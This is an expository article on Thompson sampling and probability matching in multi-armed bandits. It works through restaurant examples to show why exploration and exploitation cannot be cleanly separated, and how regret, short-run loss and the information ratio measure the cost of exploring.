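# Thompson sampling and probability matching under strategic manipulation: why exploration and exploitation are hard to separate

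## Bandit problems, Thompson sampling and the people who respond to it

Thompson sampling is a rule for repeatedly choosing among options of uncertain quality, such as treatments in a medical trial, headlines on a news site or restaurants on a recommendation platform. For each choice, the rule makes one random draw per option from a probability distribution that summarises the evidence about that option, then picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little evidence behind them sometimes get high draws, so the rule occasionally tries them and the evidence grows. The procedure doesn't label these choices as experiments, which makes it hard to tell who bears the burden of the experiments and who can exploit them. This problem becomes pressing when the people involved respond to the rule. Restaurants may want more recommendations, contractors may want a higher price, and diners may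 prefer to let others try a new restaurant first.

### The bandit problem

The mathematical setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay out at different, unposted rates. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, it picks one arm, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and observes only that reward. Each arm has its own fixed, initially unknown reward distribution, and every pick of that arm produces an independent draw from it. The simplest reward distribution is the Bernoulli, which pays 1 or 0 and is completely described by its success probability. The party that runs the algorithm, whether a hospital, a website or a buyer of services, is called the principal.

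Exploitation means picking the arm that looks best on present evidence, while exploration means picking an arm to learn from its reward. A principal that only exploits can get stuck. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three Bernoulli arms whose true success probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy rule always picks the arm with the highest estimated mean. Suppose it begins with the worst arm and gets two successes in a row, while the estimates for the other two arms remain at their starting value of 0.5. With more trials, the estimate for the worst arm settles towards 0.7. Because this is still above 0.5, the greedy rule keeps picking that arm and never discovers the one with a success probability of 0.9.

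The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the truly best arm. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the largest of these means, and $a_t$ for the arm picked in round $t$. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Since the picks depend on chance, theorems usually bound the expected regret. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, also write it as a sum over the arms, where each term is the gap between the best mean and the arm's own mean, multiplied by the expected number of times the algorithm picks that arm. If the best arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, each pick of the other arm loses 0.2 successes in expectation, and a hundred picks lose 20.

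Regret is of limited use for showing who bears the losses, for two reasons. Nobody can calculate it while the algorithm runs, because the formula requires the true means, which are unknown. It is also a total, so it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A regret of 20 could mean that 20,000 visitors to a website each lost a thousandth of a click, or that 100 patients each had a 20-percentage-point lower chance of recovery.

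A second version of the measure, Bayesian regret, averages regret over a prior, which is a probability distribution over an arm's mean reward before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior once they have. Suppose one arm certainly pays 0.5 on average and a second pays either 0.3 or 0.7, with even odds. An algorithm that always picks the first arm has no regret if the second is bad and a regret of 0.2 per round if the second is good, so its Bayesian regret is 0.1 per round. Bayesian regret can be low even when the algorithm performs poorly for means that are unlikely under the prior, whereas a bound on ordinary expected regret has to hold whatever the true means are.

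### Three algorithms

Epsilon-greedy adds random exploration to the greedy rule. It makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε, so a log of which choices were random is a complete list of the experiments. These experiments can be wasteful because, as Russo and colleagues point out, the random picks fall on an arm that is almost certainly inferior as often as on one that has barely been tried.

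UCB, short for upper confidence bound, needs no coin. It gives each arm an index, made up of the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest index. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains the bonus in UCB1, a common version, as a high-probability bound on the distance between the observed average and the true mean. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, use a version in which the index of arm $i$ is

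$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average observed reward, $n_i$ the number of trials of the arm so far, and $\sigma$ a known measure of how noisy rewards are. The bonus shrinks as trials accumulate. Anyone with the data can spot the exploratory rounds here too: they are the ones in which the bonus overturned the ranking by averages.

Thompson sampling uses the posterior instead. For Bernoulli rewards, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β). Under Beta(1,1), every success probability is equally likely. Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. Arms the algorithm did not pick keep their parameters. Suppose a platform starts a new restaurant at Beta(1,1) and sends it three diners, two of whom are satisfied. The posterior is then Beta(3,2),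 with mean 0.6. If a fourth diner is dissatisfied, the posterior becomes Beta(3,3) and the mean drops to 0.5.

For the fifth diner, the platform draws one number from Beta(3,3) and one from the posterior of every other restaurant. Suppose the draws are 0.63 for the new restaurant and 0.59 for an established rival whose long record puts its mean very near 0.6. The fifth diner goes to the new restaurant, although the rival has the higher estimated mean. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) describes the algorithm as acting for one round as if the draws were the true means, then observing the reward, updating the posterior and starting again. Each draw is a plausible success probability for the restaurant, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as a simulated verdict from one diner.

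A record from the same tutorial shows how differently the three rules behave on identical evidence. Two arms have a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has five trials with two successes. With ε = 0.1 for epsilon-greedy, and σ = 0.5 and T = 10,000 for UCB, the next round looks like this:

| Arm | Successes in trials | Epsilon-greedy: chance of being next | UCB: index | Thompson sampling: chance of being next |
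|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 in 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 400 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.54 | about 0 |
| 3 | 2 in 5 | 0.03 | 2.44 | 0.18 |

UCB is certain to pick arm 3, whose index is above 1 because five trials are too few to give a useful upper bound on its mean. If arm 3 kept succeeding 40% of the time, UCB would stay with it until it had about 175 trials, then return to arm 1. Epsilon-greedy mostly exploits and divides its exploration evenly among the arms. Thompson sampling effectively never picks arm 2 and picks arm 3 with probability 0.18. This is the share of arm 3's posterior, Beta(3,4), that lies above roughly 0.6, so it is also the probability, on present evidence, that arm 3 is the best of the three.

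Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one. An apparently weaker arm's share of plays therefore falls as evidence comes in, without a preset schedule for reducing exploration. *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (Scott, 2010) compares an arm that has 20 successes and 30 failures with a rival that has 2 successes and 1 failure. The first arm still has about an 18% chance of being the better one. If the rival has the same success rate on a larger sample, 20 successes and 10 failures, that chance drops to 0.8%.

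Thompson sampling is convenient but opaque. Qu and colleagues observe that epsilon-greedy and UCB make exploration and exploitation explicit parts of their design, whereas the steps of Thompson sampling reveal no explicit trade-off between the two. Thompson sampling has no separate random decision to explore that could be logged, as in epsilon-greedy, and no exploration bonus that could be subtracted, as in UCB. The same kind of draw sends one diner to an untested restaurant and the next to the favourite.

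### History

W. R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for medical trials with two treatments, suggesting that the share of patients given each treatment should be guided by the posterior probability that it is the better one. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020), this seems to have been the first adaptive trial design of any kind. Little came of it for most of the century. Bandit theory developed from other ideas, from Herbert Robbins's formulation of the problem in 1952 to Lai and Robbins's work on regret in 1985, which led to UCB. In medicine, a 1985 trial damaged the reputation of adaptive designs in general. It tested ECMO, a heart-lung bypass for newborns with respiratory failure, using a different adaptive rule that shifted patients towards whichever treatment had been succeeding. All eleven babies who received ECMO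 survived, and the one who received the conventional treatment died. A comparison with a single control patient convinced few people, and trial designers largely avoided adaptive randomisation for some twenty years.

Web applications revived interest in Thompson sampling. Scott, at Google, argued in 2010 that modern Bayesian computation made it easy to apply to almost any reward distribution, since it needs only one posterior draw per round. A year later Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested it at Yahoo on simulated bandits, display advertising and news recommendation. Their advertising experiment used real ads and real page visits with simulated clicks. Regret in the click-through rate was 3.81% for standard Thompson sampling, 4.14% for the best UCB variant they tried, 5.00% for pure exploitation and 31.95% for random choice. Chapelle and Li suggest that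 pure exploitation came close to Thompson sampling because changing contexts produce some exploration even when the algorithm isn't designed to explore.

They suspected that the algorithm had stayed unpopular because it lacked theory, which followed almost immediately. Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic bound on its regret. With two arms whose means differ by Δ, expected regret after T rounds is at most of order $\ln T/\Delta + 1/\Delta^3$. Lai and Robbins had already shown that logarithmic growth in T is the slowest possible. The following year, other researchers proved that for large T the algorithm also attains the best possible constant factor.

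Clinical researchers have returned to the method more cautiously. Robertson and colleagues list the BATTLE and I-SPY 2 cancer trials and the pneumonia trial REMAP-CAP among those with Bayesian adaptive randomisation in Thompson's spirit, and *Bayesian Optimal Phase II design with optimised stopping boundaries and response-adaptive randomisation* (2025) applies his 1933 rule to early-stage trials. Thall and colleagues criticise Thompson sampling because, in their simulated two-arm trials with up to 200 patients, it had as much as a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the inferior treatment than to the better one. That figure comes from the least favourable settings they simulated, but it shows that the number of patients given the worse treatment can vary widely from one run to the next, even when average regret is low.

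### Three parties with a stake in the choice

In all of this work, rewards come from sources with no stake in how often they are chosen, such as slot machines. A restaurant, however, has an interest in how often a platform recommends it. Strategic behaviour can enter a bandit problem through the rewards, the prices, or the decision whether to follow a recommendation.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a platform such as Yelp, which recommends one restaurant to each user and learns from how satisfied the user is. A restaurant can offer a discount or a free dish to get better feedback than its ordinary service would earn. In their model, each arm has a limited budget for such manipulation and wants the algorithm to pick it as often as possible, while the principal sees only the inflated reward. An inferior arm's interest directly conflicts with the principal's, because expected regret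 is each arm's gap times its expected number of picks, summed over the inferior arms, and each arm is trying to increase its picks. The Beta update also suggests that a discount has the most effect when an arm is new. One extra success raises a new arm's mean from 0.5 to 0.67, but raises the mean of an arm with 600 successes in 1,000 trials by less than 0.001.

Providers can also manipulate a bandit algorithm by misreporting their costs. Consider a landlord who hires one of several plumbers for each repair. As in any bandit problem, the landlord learns the quality of each plumber's work from experience, but only the plumber knows what the job costs to do. A plumber whose cost is £80 may quote £100. The quote influences which plumbers the landlord tries, which affects what the landlord learns about them and who gets future work. Procurement and crowdsourcing, which Slivkins lists among the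 economic applications of bandits, are similar in that the principal decides which items to buy or which workers to assign, and at what prices.

The third party is the user who may ignore a recommendation. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) starts with a user whom a platform nudges towards an untested option. This user bears the whole loss if the option is bad, while the many users who arrive later benefit from the information. A self-interested user would therefore prefer the option that looks best now. The platform cannot compel anyone, but it could offer compensation, and it knows what happened to earlier users, while the newcomer sees only a recommendation. Agrawal and Goyal use the prior inside the algorithm to record what the data have shown so far, and their regret bound holds whether or not anyone believes the prior. In Sellke and Slivkins's model,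 the prior is the users' actual belief, which the platform shares, and users reason from it about what a recommendation implies.

An incentive guarantee is a proved statement about how much a strategic party can gain, or how much damage it can do, under stated assumptions about what it knows and wants. For arms that inflate their rewards, the guarantee is an upper bound on the principal's regret that holds however the arms spend their budgets. It does not make honesty the arms' best strategy, so the restaurants may still offer discounts. For providers, the guarantee is a truthful mechanism, a rule for choices and payments under which no provider gains by misstating its cost. For users, the guarantee is Bayesian incentive-compatibility, which requires that a user who receives a recommendation believes the recommended arm is at least as good as any other. None of the three guarantees implies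 another. For example, a bound on regret gives a diner no reason to follow a recommendation, and diners' compliance does not stop a plumber from padding a quote.

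## Probability matching: why no single round is an exploration round

In the three-arm record, Thompson sampling had a 0.18 chance of picking arm 3, which was also the probability that arm 3 was the best. These probabilities are equal in every round and for any number of arms. An example with two restaurants shows why. Restaurant A has a long enough record for the platform to know that it satisfies 60% of diners. Restaurant B has just opened, and the platform considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. A is the greedy choice because its mean is 0.6 and B's estimated mean is 0.5.

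The platform is certain about A, so A's draw is always 0.6, and B's draw beats it with probability 0.4. The platform's beliefs also give B a 0.4 probability of being the better restaurant, because B's draw comes from the distribution that describes those beliefs.

### The matching identity

The general argument is hardly longer. Write θ for the list of true means and θ′ for the list of draws. Given the data, the posterior describes what the algorithm believes about θ, and θ′ is a random draw from that posterior. The two lists therefore have the same distribution, and so do the positions of their largest entries. The largest entry of θ belongs to the best arm, and the largest entry of θ′ belongs to the arm that the algorithm picks. For every arm $i$, then,

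$$\Pr[a_t = i \mid \text{data}] = \Pr[\text{arm } i \text{ is best} \mid \text{data}].$$

In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) state that, given the history, the chosen arm and the optimal arm are identically distributed. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) attributes the name "probability matching" to this match between the distribution of choices and the posterior distribution of the best arm. To handle ties, *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) counts an arm as optimal only if it has the highest mean and wins the tie-break.

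The identity requires exactly one draw per arm. If the platform averaged two draws for B, the average would exceed 0.6 with probability 0.32. With more and more draws, the average would approach 0.5 and the algorithm would become greedy. If the platform instead kept the higher of two draws, it would pick B with probability 0.64.

Instead of using draws, a principal can calculate that B is best with probability 0.4 and toss a coin that picks B with that probability. The resulting behaviour is the same. Trial designers often start from the calculated probabilities because they want to adjust them. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes a common adjustment called damping, which raises each probability to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. A power of 0.5 would raise B's share from 0.40 to about 0.45. Designers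 may also set upper and lower limits to keep each treatment's share from getting too close to 0 or 1. Rules adjusted in these ways no longer match probabilities exactly.

The right-hand side of the identity is a belief, which can be wrong. If B actually satisfies only 30% of diners, the platform still picks it with probability 0.4 in this round. Even by the platform's own beliefs, matching is less likely than the greedy choice to pick the better restaurant in a single round. The draw adds no information about which restaurant is better to what the data already contain, so matching picks the better one with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for the greedy choice.

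### Matching a frequency and matching a belief

Psychologists use "probability matching" for a different phenomenon with the same arithmetic. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly guesses which of two coloured lights will come on. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives an example in which the light is green 70% of the time and blue otherwise. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green on about 70% of trials, which makes them right on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. In general, if the more common outcome has probability $p$, matching is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while always guessing that outcome is right with probability $p$ (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017, *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*).

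These people match their guesses to the frequency of an outcome, whereas Thompson sampling matches its choices to the probability that an option is the best one. If Thompson sampling were used to guess the lights, starting with a uniform prior over the share of green, it would guess green with probability 0.89 after seven green lights in ten, and with probability above 0.9999 after seventy in a hundred. A frequency matcher would guess green 70% of the time in both cases, and would keep doing so even after learning the true frequency.

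The literature doesn't agree on whether Thompson sampling is a form of probability matching. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) calls the two distinct and avoids the term "probability matching" for the algorithm. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) classes Thompson sampling as a form of probability matching in which the probabilities are not known. The survey's usage is safer, because a small mistake in the algorithm turns one kind of matching into the other. Russo and colleagues warn against this mistake, which is to draw a simulated outcome for each arm instead of a plausible mean. Suppose two arms have known success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and a rule simulates one success or failure for each, picks the arm with the better result and breaks ties with a fair coin. This rule picks the better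 arm with probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7, however much data it has, whereas Thompson sampling would pick it every time.

People match probabilities less uniformly than the textbook case suggests. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons closely similar tasks. They found matching only in people, and only in the simplest task with two options. When one option was rewarded 70% of the time, people given 240 trials were choosing it significantly more than 70% of the time by about halfway. The baboons mostly chose the better option throughout, except when the procedure meant that errors had little consequence.

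Matched behaviour also doesn't show why someone matches. Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that a person who repeats a winning guess and switches after a losing one will also guess green 70% of the time, without intending to match. They fitted a learning model to 84 participants and attributed more of the lost performance to exploration (19%) than to a search for patterns (6%). Exploration doesn't help in this task, because people see which guess was correct whatever they choose. Thompson sampling would waste some guesses there too. Its randomness can help only when the algorithm sees just the reward of the arm it picked, as in a bandit problem.

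As the platform learns, B's share of picks has no built-in tendency to fall, unlike a planned exploration budget. Suppose the platform sends a diner to B and, by its current beliefs, the diner is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied. If the diner is satisfied, the probability that B is better than A rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and if not, it falls to 0.16. The expected new probability is therefore still 0.4. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) shows that, in general, the matched probabilities form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is always its present value.

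### One behaviour, many exploration rates

An exploration rate should be easy to report for an algorithm of this kind. But there are two ways to describe what the platform does with the next diner.

In one description, the platform makes the greedy choice, A, with probability 0.6 and otherwise explores by picking B, so its exploration rate is 0.4. In the other, it makes the greedy choice with probability 0.2 and otherwise explores by tossing a fair coin between A and B, so its exploration rate is 0.8. The second description gives A a total probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both descriptions therefore give the diner the same odds as Thompson sampling, even though their exploration rates differ.

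Nor are these the only candidates. Any exploration rate ε from 0.4 to 1 will do, provided that an exploring platform picks B with probability 0.4/ε. At ε = 1 the platform never exploits at all and explores every time with a coin weighted 60 to 40. The ambiguity remains as evidence comes in, although the rates have to change to keep up with the beliefs:

| Record of B | Greedy choice | Thompson sampling: chance of B | Exploration rate if exploring means taking the other arm | Exploration rate if exploring means a fair coin |
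|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diners | A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One satisfied | B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| One dissatisfied | A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A longer log of recommendations wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions, because both assign the same probability to every possible log. Unlike epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling also has no record of coin tosses to check.

The ambiguity matters when something depends on which rounds count as exploration. Suppose a platform promised a voucher to every diner on whom it explored. Out of a hundred diners in the opening position, it would expect to owe 40 vouchers under one description of the algorithm and 80 under the other, and half of those 80 would go to diners sent to the established favourite. A payment based on where the diner was sent, such as the compensation that makes a short-sighted diner willing to try B, avoids this problem because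 it does not depend on how anyone describes the algorithm.

### Non-greedy choices and lessons from greedy ones

The lowest rate in that range, 0.4, is the probability that the platform departs from the greedy choice. It has some claim to being the natural rate because anyone with the data can see whether the platform departed, but departing from the greedy choice is not the same as learning something.

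At the start, the non-greedy choice is also the informative one, because the platform already knows A's mean and can learn only from a visit to B. After one satisfied diner at B, B's estimated mean rises to 0.67, which makes B the greedy choice. The platform sends the next diner to A with probability 0.36, and that visit would count as "exploration" even though the platform learns nothing from it. A visit to B would count as "exploitation", although it would move the probability that B is better from 0.64 to 0.78 if the diner is satisfied, or to 0.35 if not.

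The label becomes even stranger with more arms. Suppose three new restaurants open instead of one, each with a uniform prior. A has the highest estimated mean, but it is the best of the four only if all three newcomers fall below 0.6, which has probability 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. Each newcomer is best with probability 0.26. Thompson sampling therefore picks A, the greedy arm, less often than any other arm, and 78% of choices would count as exploration.

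Defining exploration by its purpose doesn't avoid these difficulties. Under that definition, a choice is exploratory if the algorithm makes it in order to learn something, but Thompson sampling never estimates what information is worth. If the platform were to close tomorrow, making anything learned today useless, the algorithm would still send today's last diner to B with probability 0.4. It would do the same if it could no longer record the diner's verdict. The probabilities depend only on its current beliefs about the means, which are the same in all of these cases.

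### The draw as a mean plus noise

Another proposal is to split each draw into the arm's estimated mean, which would be the exploiting part, and a random deviation from that mean, which would be the exploring part. The appendix to *Deep Bandits Show-Off* (2021) describes Thompson sampling in nearly these terms, with the posterior mean representing exploitation and the posterior variance promoting exploration.

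May, Korda and colleagues (2012) examined this split in *Optimistic Bayesian Sampling in Contextual-Bandit Problems* and found that the deviation is a poor exploration bonus because it averages zero and is often negative. In the opening position, B's deviation is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so it is a penalty half of the time. The problem is worst when the uncertain arm is in the lead. After one satisfied diner, B has a mean of 0.67, and a platform that knew this figure for certain would pick B every time. Because the platform is uncertain, it picks B only 64% of the time, even though B is the only restaurant it can still learn about.

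When both posteriors are Gaussian, the odds of picking an arm don't depend on which arm is uncertain. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* shows that, with two arms, the probability of picking one depends on the difference between the estimated means and on the sum of the two variances. Suppose the means are 0.6 and 0.5, one arm's mean is known exactly, and the posterior for the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. Thompson sampling picks the arm with the lower mean 37% of the time, whichever arm is uncertain. That pick is informative if the lower-mean arm is the uncertain one, but it reveals nothing new if that arm's mean is already known.

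May and colleagues responded with optimistic Bayesian sampling, which replaces every negative deviation with zero so that an arm's score never drops below its estimated mean. This makes no difference in the opening position, since only draws above 0.6 matter there. After one satisfied diner, the new rule picks B with certainty. It outperformed Thompson sampling in all of their tests, which included simulated bandits and Yahoo's news data. The rule has an exploration bonus that is never negative, but it no longer matches probabilities.

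Proofs about regret split each round's loss in two as well, and that split is just as flexible. Russo and Van Roy attach to each arm a number $U$, calculated in any way they like from the data. By the matching identity, $U$ has the same expected value for the chosen arm $a_t$ as for the best arm $a^*$. They can therefore add one and subtract the other, and the expected regret of a round becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a_t) - \mu(a_t)] + \mathbb{E}[\mu(a^*) - U(a^*)].$$

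If $U$ is an upper confidence bound, the left-hand term reflects the uncertainty about the chosen arm, which shrinks as that arm is tried more often, and the right-hand term is rarely positive. The analysis of UCB therefore carries over to Thompson sampling, whose Bayesian regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms is at most of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. The identity is also used to prove that users have reason to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

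The left-hand term can't be read as the loss from exploring, because it depends on the choice of $U$, which Thompson sampling doesn't use. In the restaurant example, setting $U$ to 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B gives terms of 0.16 and −0.04. Raising $U$ for B to 1 changes them to 0.20 and −0.08, but their sum is still 0.12.

### A formula for the balance

Qu and colleagues look for the missing trade-off by asking what Thompson sampling would optimise if it were optimising something. They measure exploitation by $x$, the expected reward of the next round, rather than by an arm's probability, because the leading arm can change from round to round. A higher $x$ means more exploitation, whichever arm leads. In the restaurant example, $x$ ranges from 0.5, if the platform always picks B, to 0.6, if it always picks A.

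Let $D$ be the difference between the two means, $\mu_A - \mu_B$, and let sign $D$ be 1 if A is better and −1 if B is. Their theorem states that Thompson sampling with two arms chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$(\mathbb{E}\max - x)^2 + v\,x, \qquad v = \mathrm{Cov}(D, \mathrm{sign}\,D).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}\max$ is the expected mean of whichever arm is truly better, which is the reward a platform with perfect knowledge would expect. The squared term pushes $x$ up, towards the greedy choice, while the term $v\,x$, called the regulariser, pushes it down.

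In the example, B is worse than A with probability 0.6, and the better mean is then 0.6. With probability 0.4, B is better and its mean averages 0.8, so $\mathbb{E}\max$ = 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. The covariance is the average of $D$ × sign $D$, which is 0.26, minus the product of the separate averages, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so $v$ = 0.24. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x$ = 0.68 − 0.24/2 = 0.56, which matches what Thompson sampling earns, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56.

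Qu and colleagues interpret $v$ as uncertainty scaled by what is at stake. It equals the variance of the sign of $D$ multiplied by the average loss from a mistake. The variance is 0.96 here, close to its maximum of 1, because the platform is far from sure which restaurant is better. Picking B when A is better loses 0.3 on average, and picking A when B is better loses 0.2, so the average loss is the midpoint, 0.25. This gives $v = 0.96 \times 0.25 = 0.24$.

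The theorem gives insight into what drives the algorithm because, for Thompson sampling, the required $v$ is a recognisable measure of uncertainty. The form of the equation is less informative, since any rule for two arms fits it if $v$ is set to twice that rule's expected regret. Thompson sampling's expected regret in this round is 0.68 − 0.56 = 0.12, which is half of $v$. For the greedy rule, which earns 0.6, a $v$ of 0.16 works. The equation can therefore describe the balance struck by any such rule, including one that gives no weight to learning.

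Scaling $v$ can make the algorithm fail, which suggests that $v$ is not a separate motive to explore. *Thompson Sampling for Device-to-Device Relay Selection Under a 3GPP-Aligned mmWave Channel Model* notes that the trade-off between exploration and exploitation arises without a separately tuned exploration parameter, which engineers count as an advantage. Qu and colleagues tried adding such a parameter by multiplying $v$ by a constant. They proved that for every constant other than 1, there is some prior under which the algorithm settles permanently on one arm even though the other may be better.

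In the restaurant example, halving $v$ makes the formula give $x$ = 0.62, which is more than even the greedy choice can earn, so the platform sends everyone to A. Because A's mean is already known, the platform learns nothing, so its beliefs never change and it never tries B. Doubling $v$ can be just as damaging. If A's known mean were 0.45, the formula would give an $x$ lower than either restaurant can provide. The platform would get as close as it could by sending everyone to A, even though A would then be the worse choice on present evidence and the platform would still learn nothing from it.

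### The squared-regret benchmark

To judge how well Thompson sampling balances exploration and exploitation, Qu and colleagues needed to compare it with a rule that plans ahead. The classic candidate, the Gittins index, maximises total reward when later rewards count for less, but it can settle permanently on an inferior arm because sufficiently distant gains are discounted too heavily to justify a loss today. Qu and colleagues instead chose to minimise the sum, over an endless future, of the square of each round's expected regret given current beliefs. If the expected total is $S$, the Bayesian regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{S\,T}$. They show that Thompson sampling keeps $S$ finite under mild conditions on the rewards. With a power lower than 2, the total would be infinite for some priors under any algorithm. The benchmark is the rule that minimises $S$, which guarantees the best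 constant in this bound but not the lowest regret at any particular $T$.

The benchmark's regulariser measures what Qu and colleagues call tension, which is the difference in how much the arms would reduce future squared regret, divided by the gap in their expected rewards. If one arm is better on both measures, the regulariser is zero and the benchmark picks that arm with certainty.

Restaurant A has the higher expected immediate reward, but only B is informative. The benchmark's closed-form solution for one known arm chooses B with probability 0.8, twice the probability under Thompson sampling. If A's mean were 0.5, choosing B would not reduce the expected immediate reward, so the benchmark would choose B every time, while Thompson sampling would still choose it half the time.

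In other situations Thompson sampling chooses an arm other than the leader too often. Qu and colleagues describe an arm whose mean has a posterior centred on 1 with variance 100, next to one centred on −1 with variance 0.01. Choosing the leader gives a higher expected reward and far more information, yet Thompson sampling picks the other arm 42% of the time. In a less extreme example from their Bernoulli experiments, one arm has the posterior Beta(5,4) and the other has Beta(7,7), which has a lower mean and is based on more trials. The benchmark always picks the leader, but Thompson sampling picks the other arm with probability 39%. Remaining uncertainty about which arm is best therefore does not reliably indicate whether a non-greedy choice is worth making.

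In simulations with two Bernoulli arms and uniform priors, the benchmark had 30% less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. A corrected version of Thompson sampling closed about 90% of this gap by choosing each round's probabilities to minimise squared regret, assuming that ordinary Thompson sampling would take over from the next round. These are short runs on small problems with correct priors, so they don't establish how large the gap would be on a real platform.

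The benchmark comes closer than anything else here to separating exploration from exploitation, because it calculates present reward and future benefit separately for each arm. Sending the next diner to B lowers expected reward by 0.1 and expected future squared regret by 0.032. The second number divided by the first, 0.32, is the benchmark's $v$. Thompson sampling calculates neither effect. Even in the benchmark, both effects come from the same visit, and the diner sent to B may well get the better meal.

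## Measuring what exploration costs

At the start of the two-restaurant example, Thompson sampling sends the next diner to B with probability 0.4, although B's estimated mean is 0.1 below A's. The loss from this exploration depends on how it is measured. Regret compares the algorithm's results with those of perfect knowledge, and short-run loss compares them with those of the greedy choice. Compensation is what a reluctant diner would have to receive to go to B, and the information ratio relates regret to how much the platform learns. These measures sometimes rank the same algorithms differently.

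### Regret and short-run loss

Thompson sampling's expected regret for the next round is 0.12. The greedy choice would still have an expected regret of 0.08, because B may be the better restaurant, so only 0.04 comes from departing from the greedy choice.

That 0.04 is the short-run loss, which is how much lower the expected reward this round is under the algorithm's choice than under the greedy choice, given current beliefs. If B's true success rate is 0.8, a diner sent there is better off than at A, but the short-run loss is still 0.1 because the platform currently expects B to be worse.

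The average loss of 0.04 is well defined, but it can't be assigned uniquely to particular rounds because the exploration rate isn't unique. The same algorithm can be described as exploring with probability 0.4 and losing 0.1 each time, or as exploring with probability 0.8 and losing 0.05 each time.

Short-run loss measures only what the present diner gives up, not what later diners gain, so a low value doesn't make an algorithm good. The greedy rule has a short-run loss of zero in every round, by definition, but in this example it sends everyone to A, learns nothing and goes on losing 0.08 per round, or 800 satisfied diners out of 10,000.

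### Regret per unit of information

Russo and Van Roy bring that gain into the calculation in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. They measure uncertainty about which arm is best by its entropy. If arm $i$ is best with probability $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when the platform is certain and largest when all arms are equally likely to be best. In the example it starts at 0.673. A visit to B lowers it to 0.547 on average, a gain of 0.126, while a visit to A leaves it unchanged. Since Thompson sampling visits B with probability 0.4, its expected gain is 0.051. The information ratio is

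$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret in round } t)^2}{\text{expected information gain in round } t},$$

which here is 0.12² / 0.051, or about 0.28.

| Chance of sending the next diner to B | Regret | Short-run loss | Information gain | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.4 (Thompson sampling) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.051 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.101 | 0.25 |
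| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.126 | 0.26 |

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best arm. The description is rough because the ratio squares the regret. The ratio also includes all the regret, even the 0.08 that the greedy choice would incur. So it isn't the extra regret from exploring divided by the extra information.

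Thompson sampling doesn't minimise the ratio here, which is lowest when choosing B with probability 0.8. Qu and colleagues' squared-regret benchmark gives the same probability. The results match because, when only one arm is informative, both criteria amount to minimising squared regret divided by the probability of choosing that arm.

The squaring is there for the sake of a theorem. By definition, a round's expected regret is the square root of its information ratio times its information gain. The gains over all rounds can't add up to more than the initial entropy, because uncertainty can't fall below zero. The sum of their square roots is largest when the gains are spread evenly over the rounds. If $\bar\Gamma$ is a cap on the ratio and $H$ is the initial entropy, it follows that

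$$\text{Bayesian regret over } T \text{ rounds} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, H\, T}.$$

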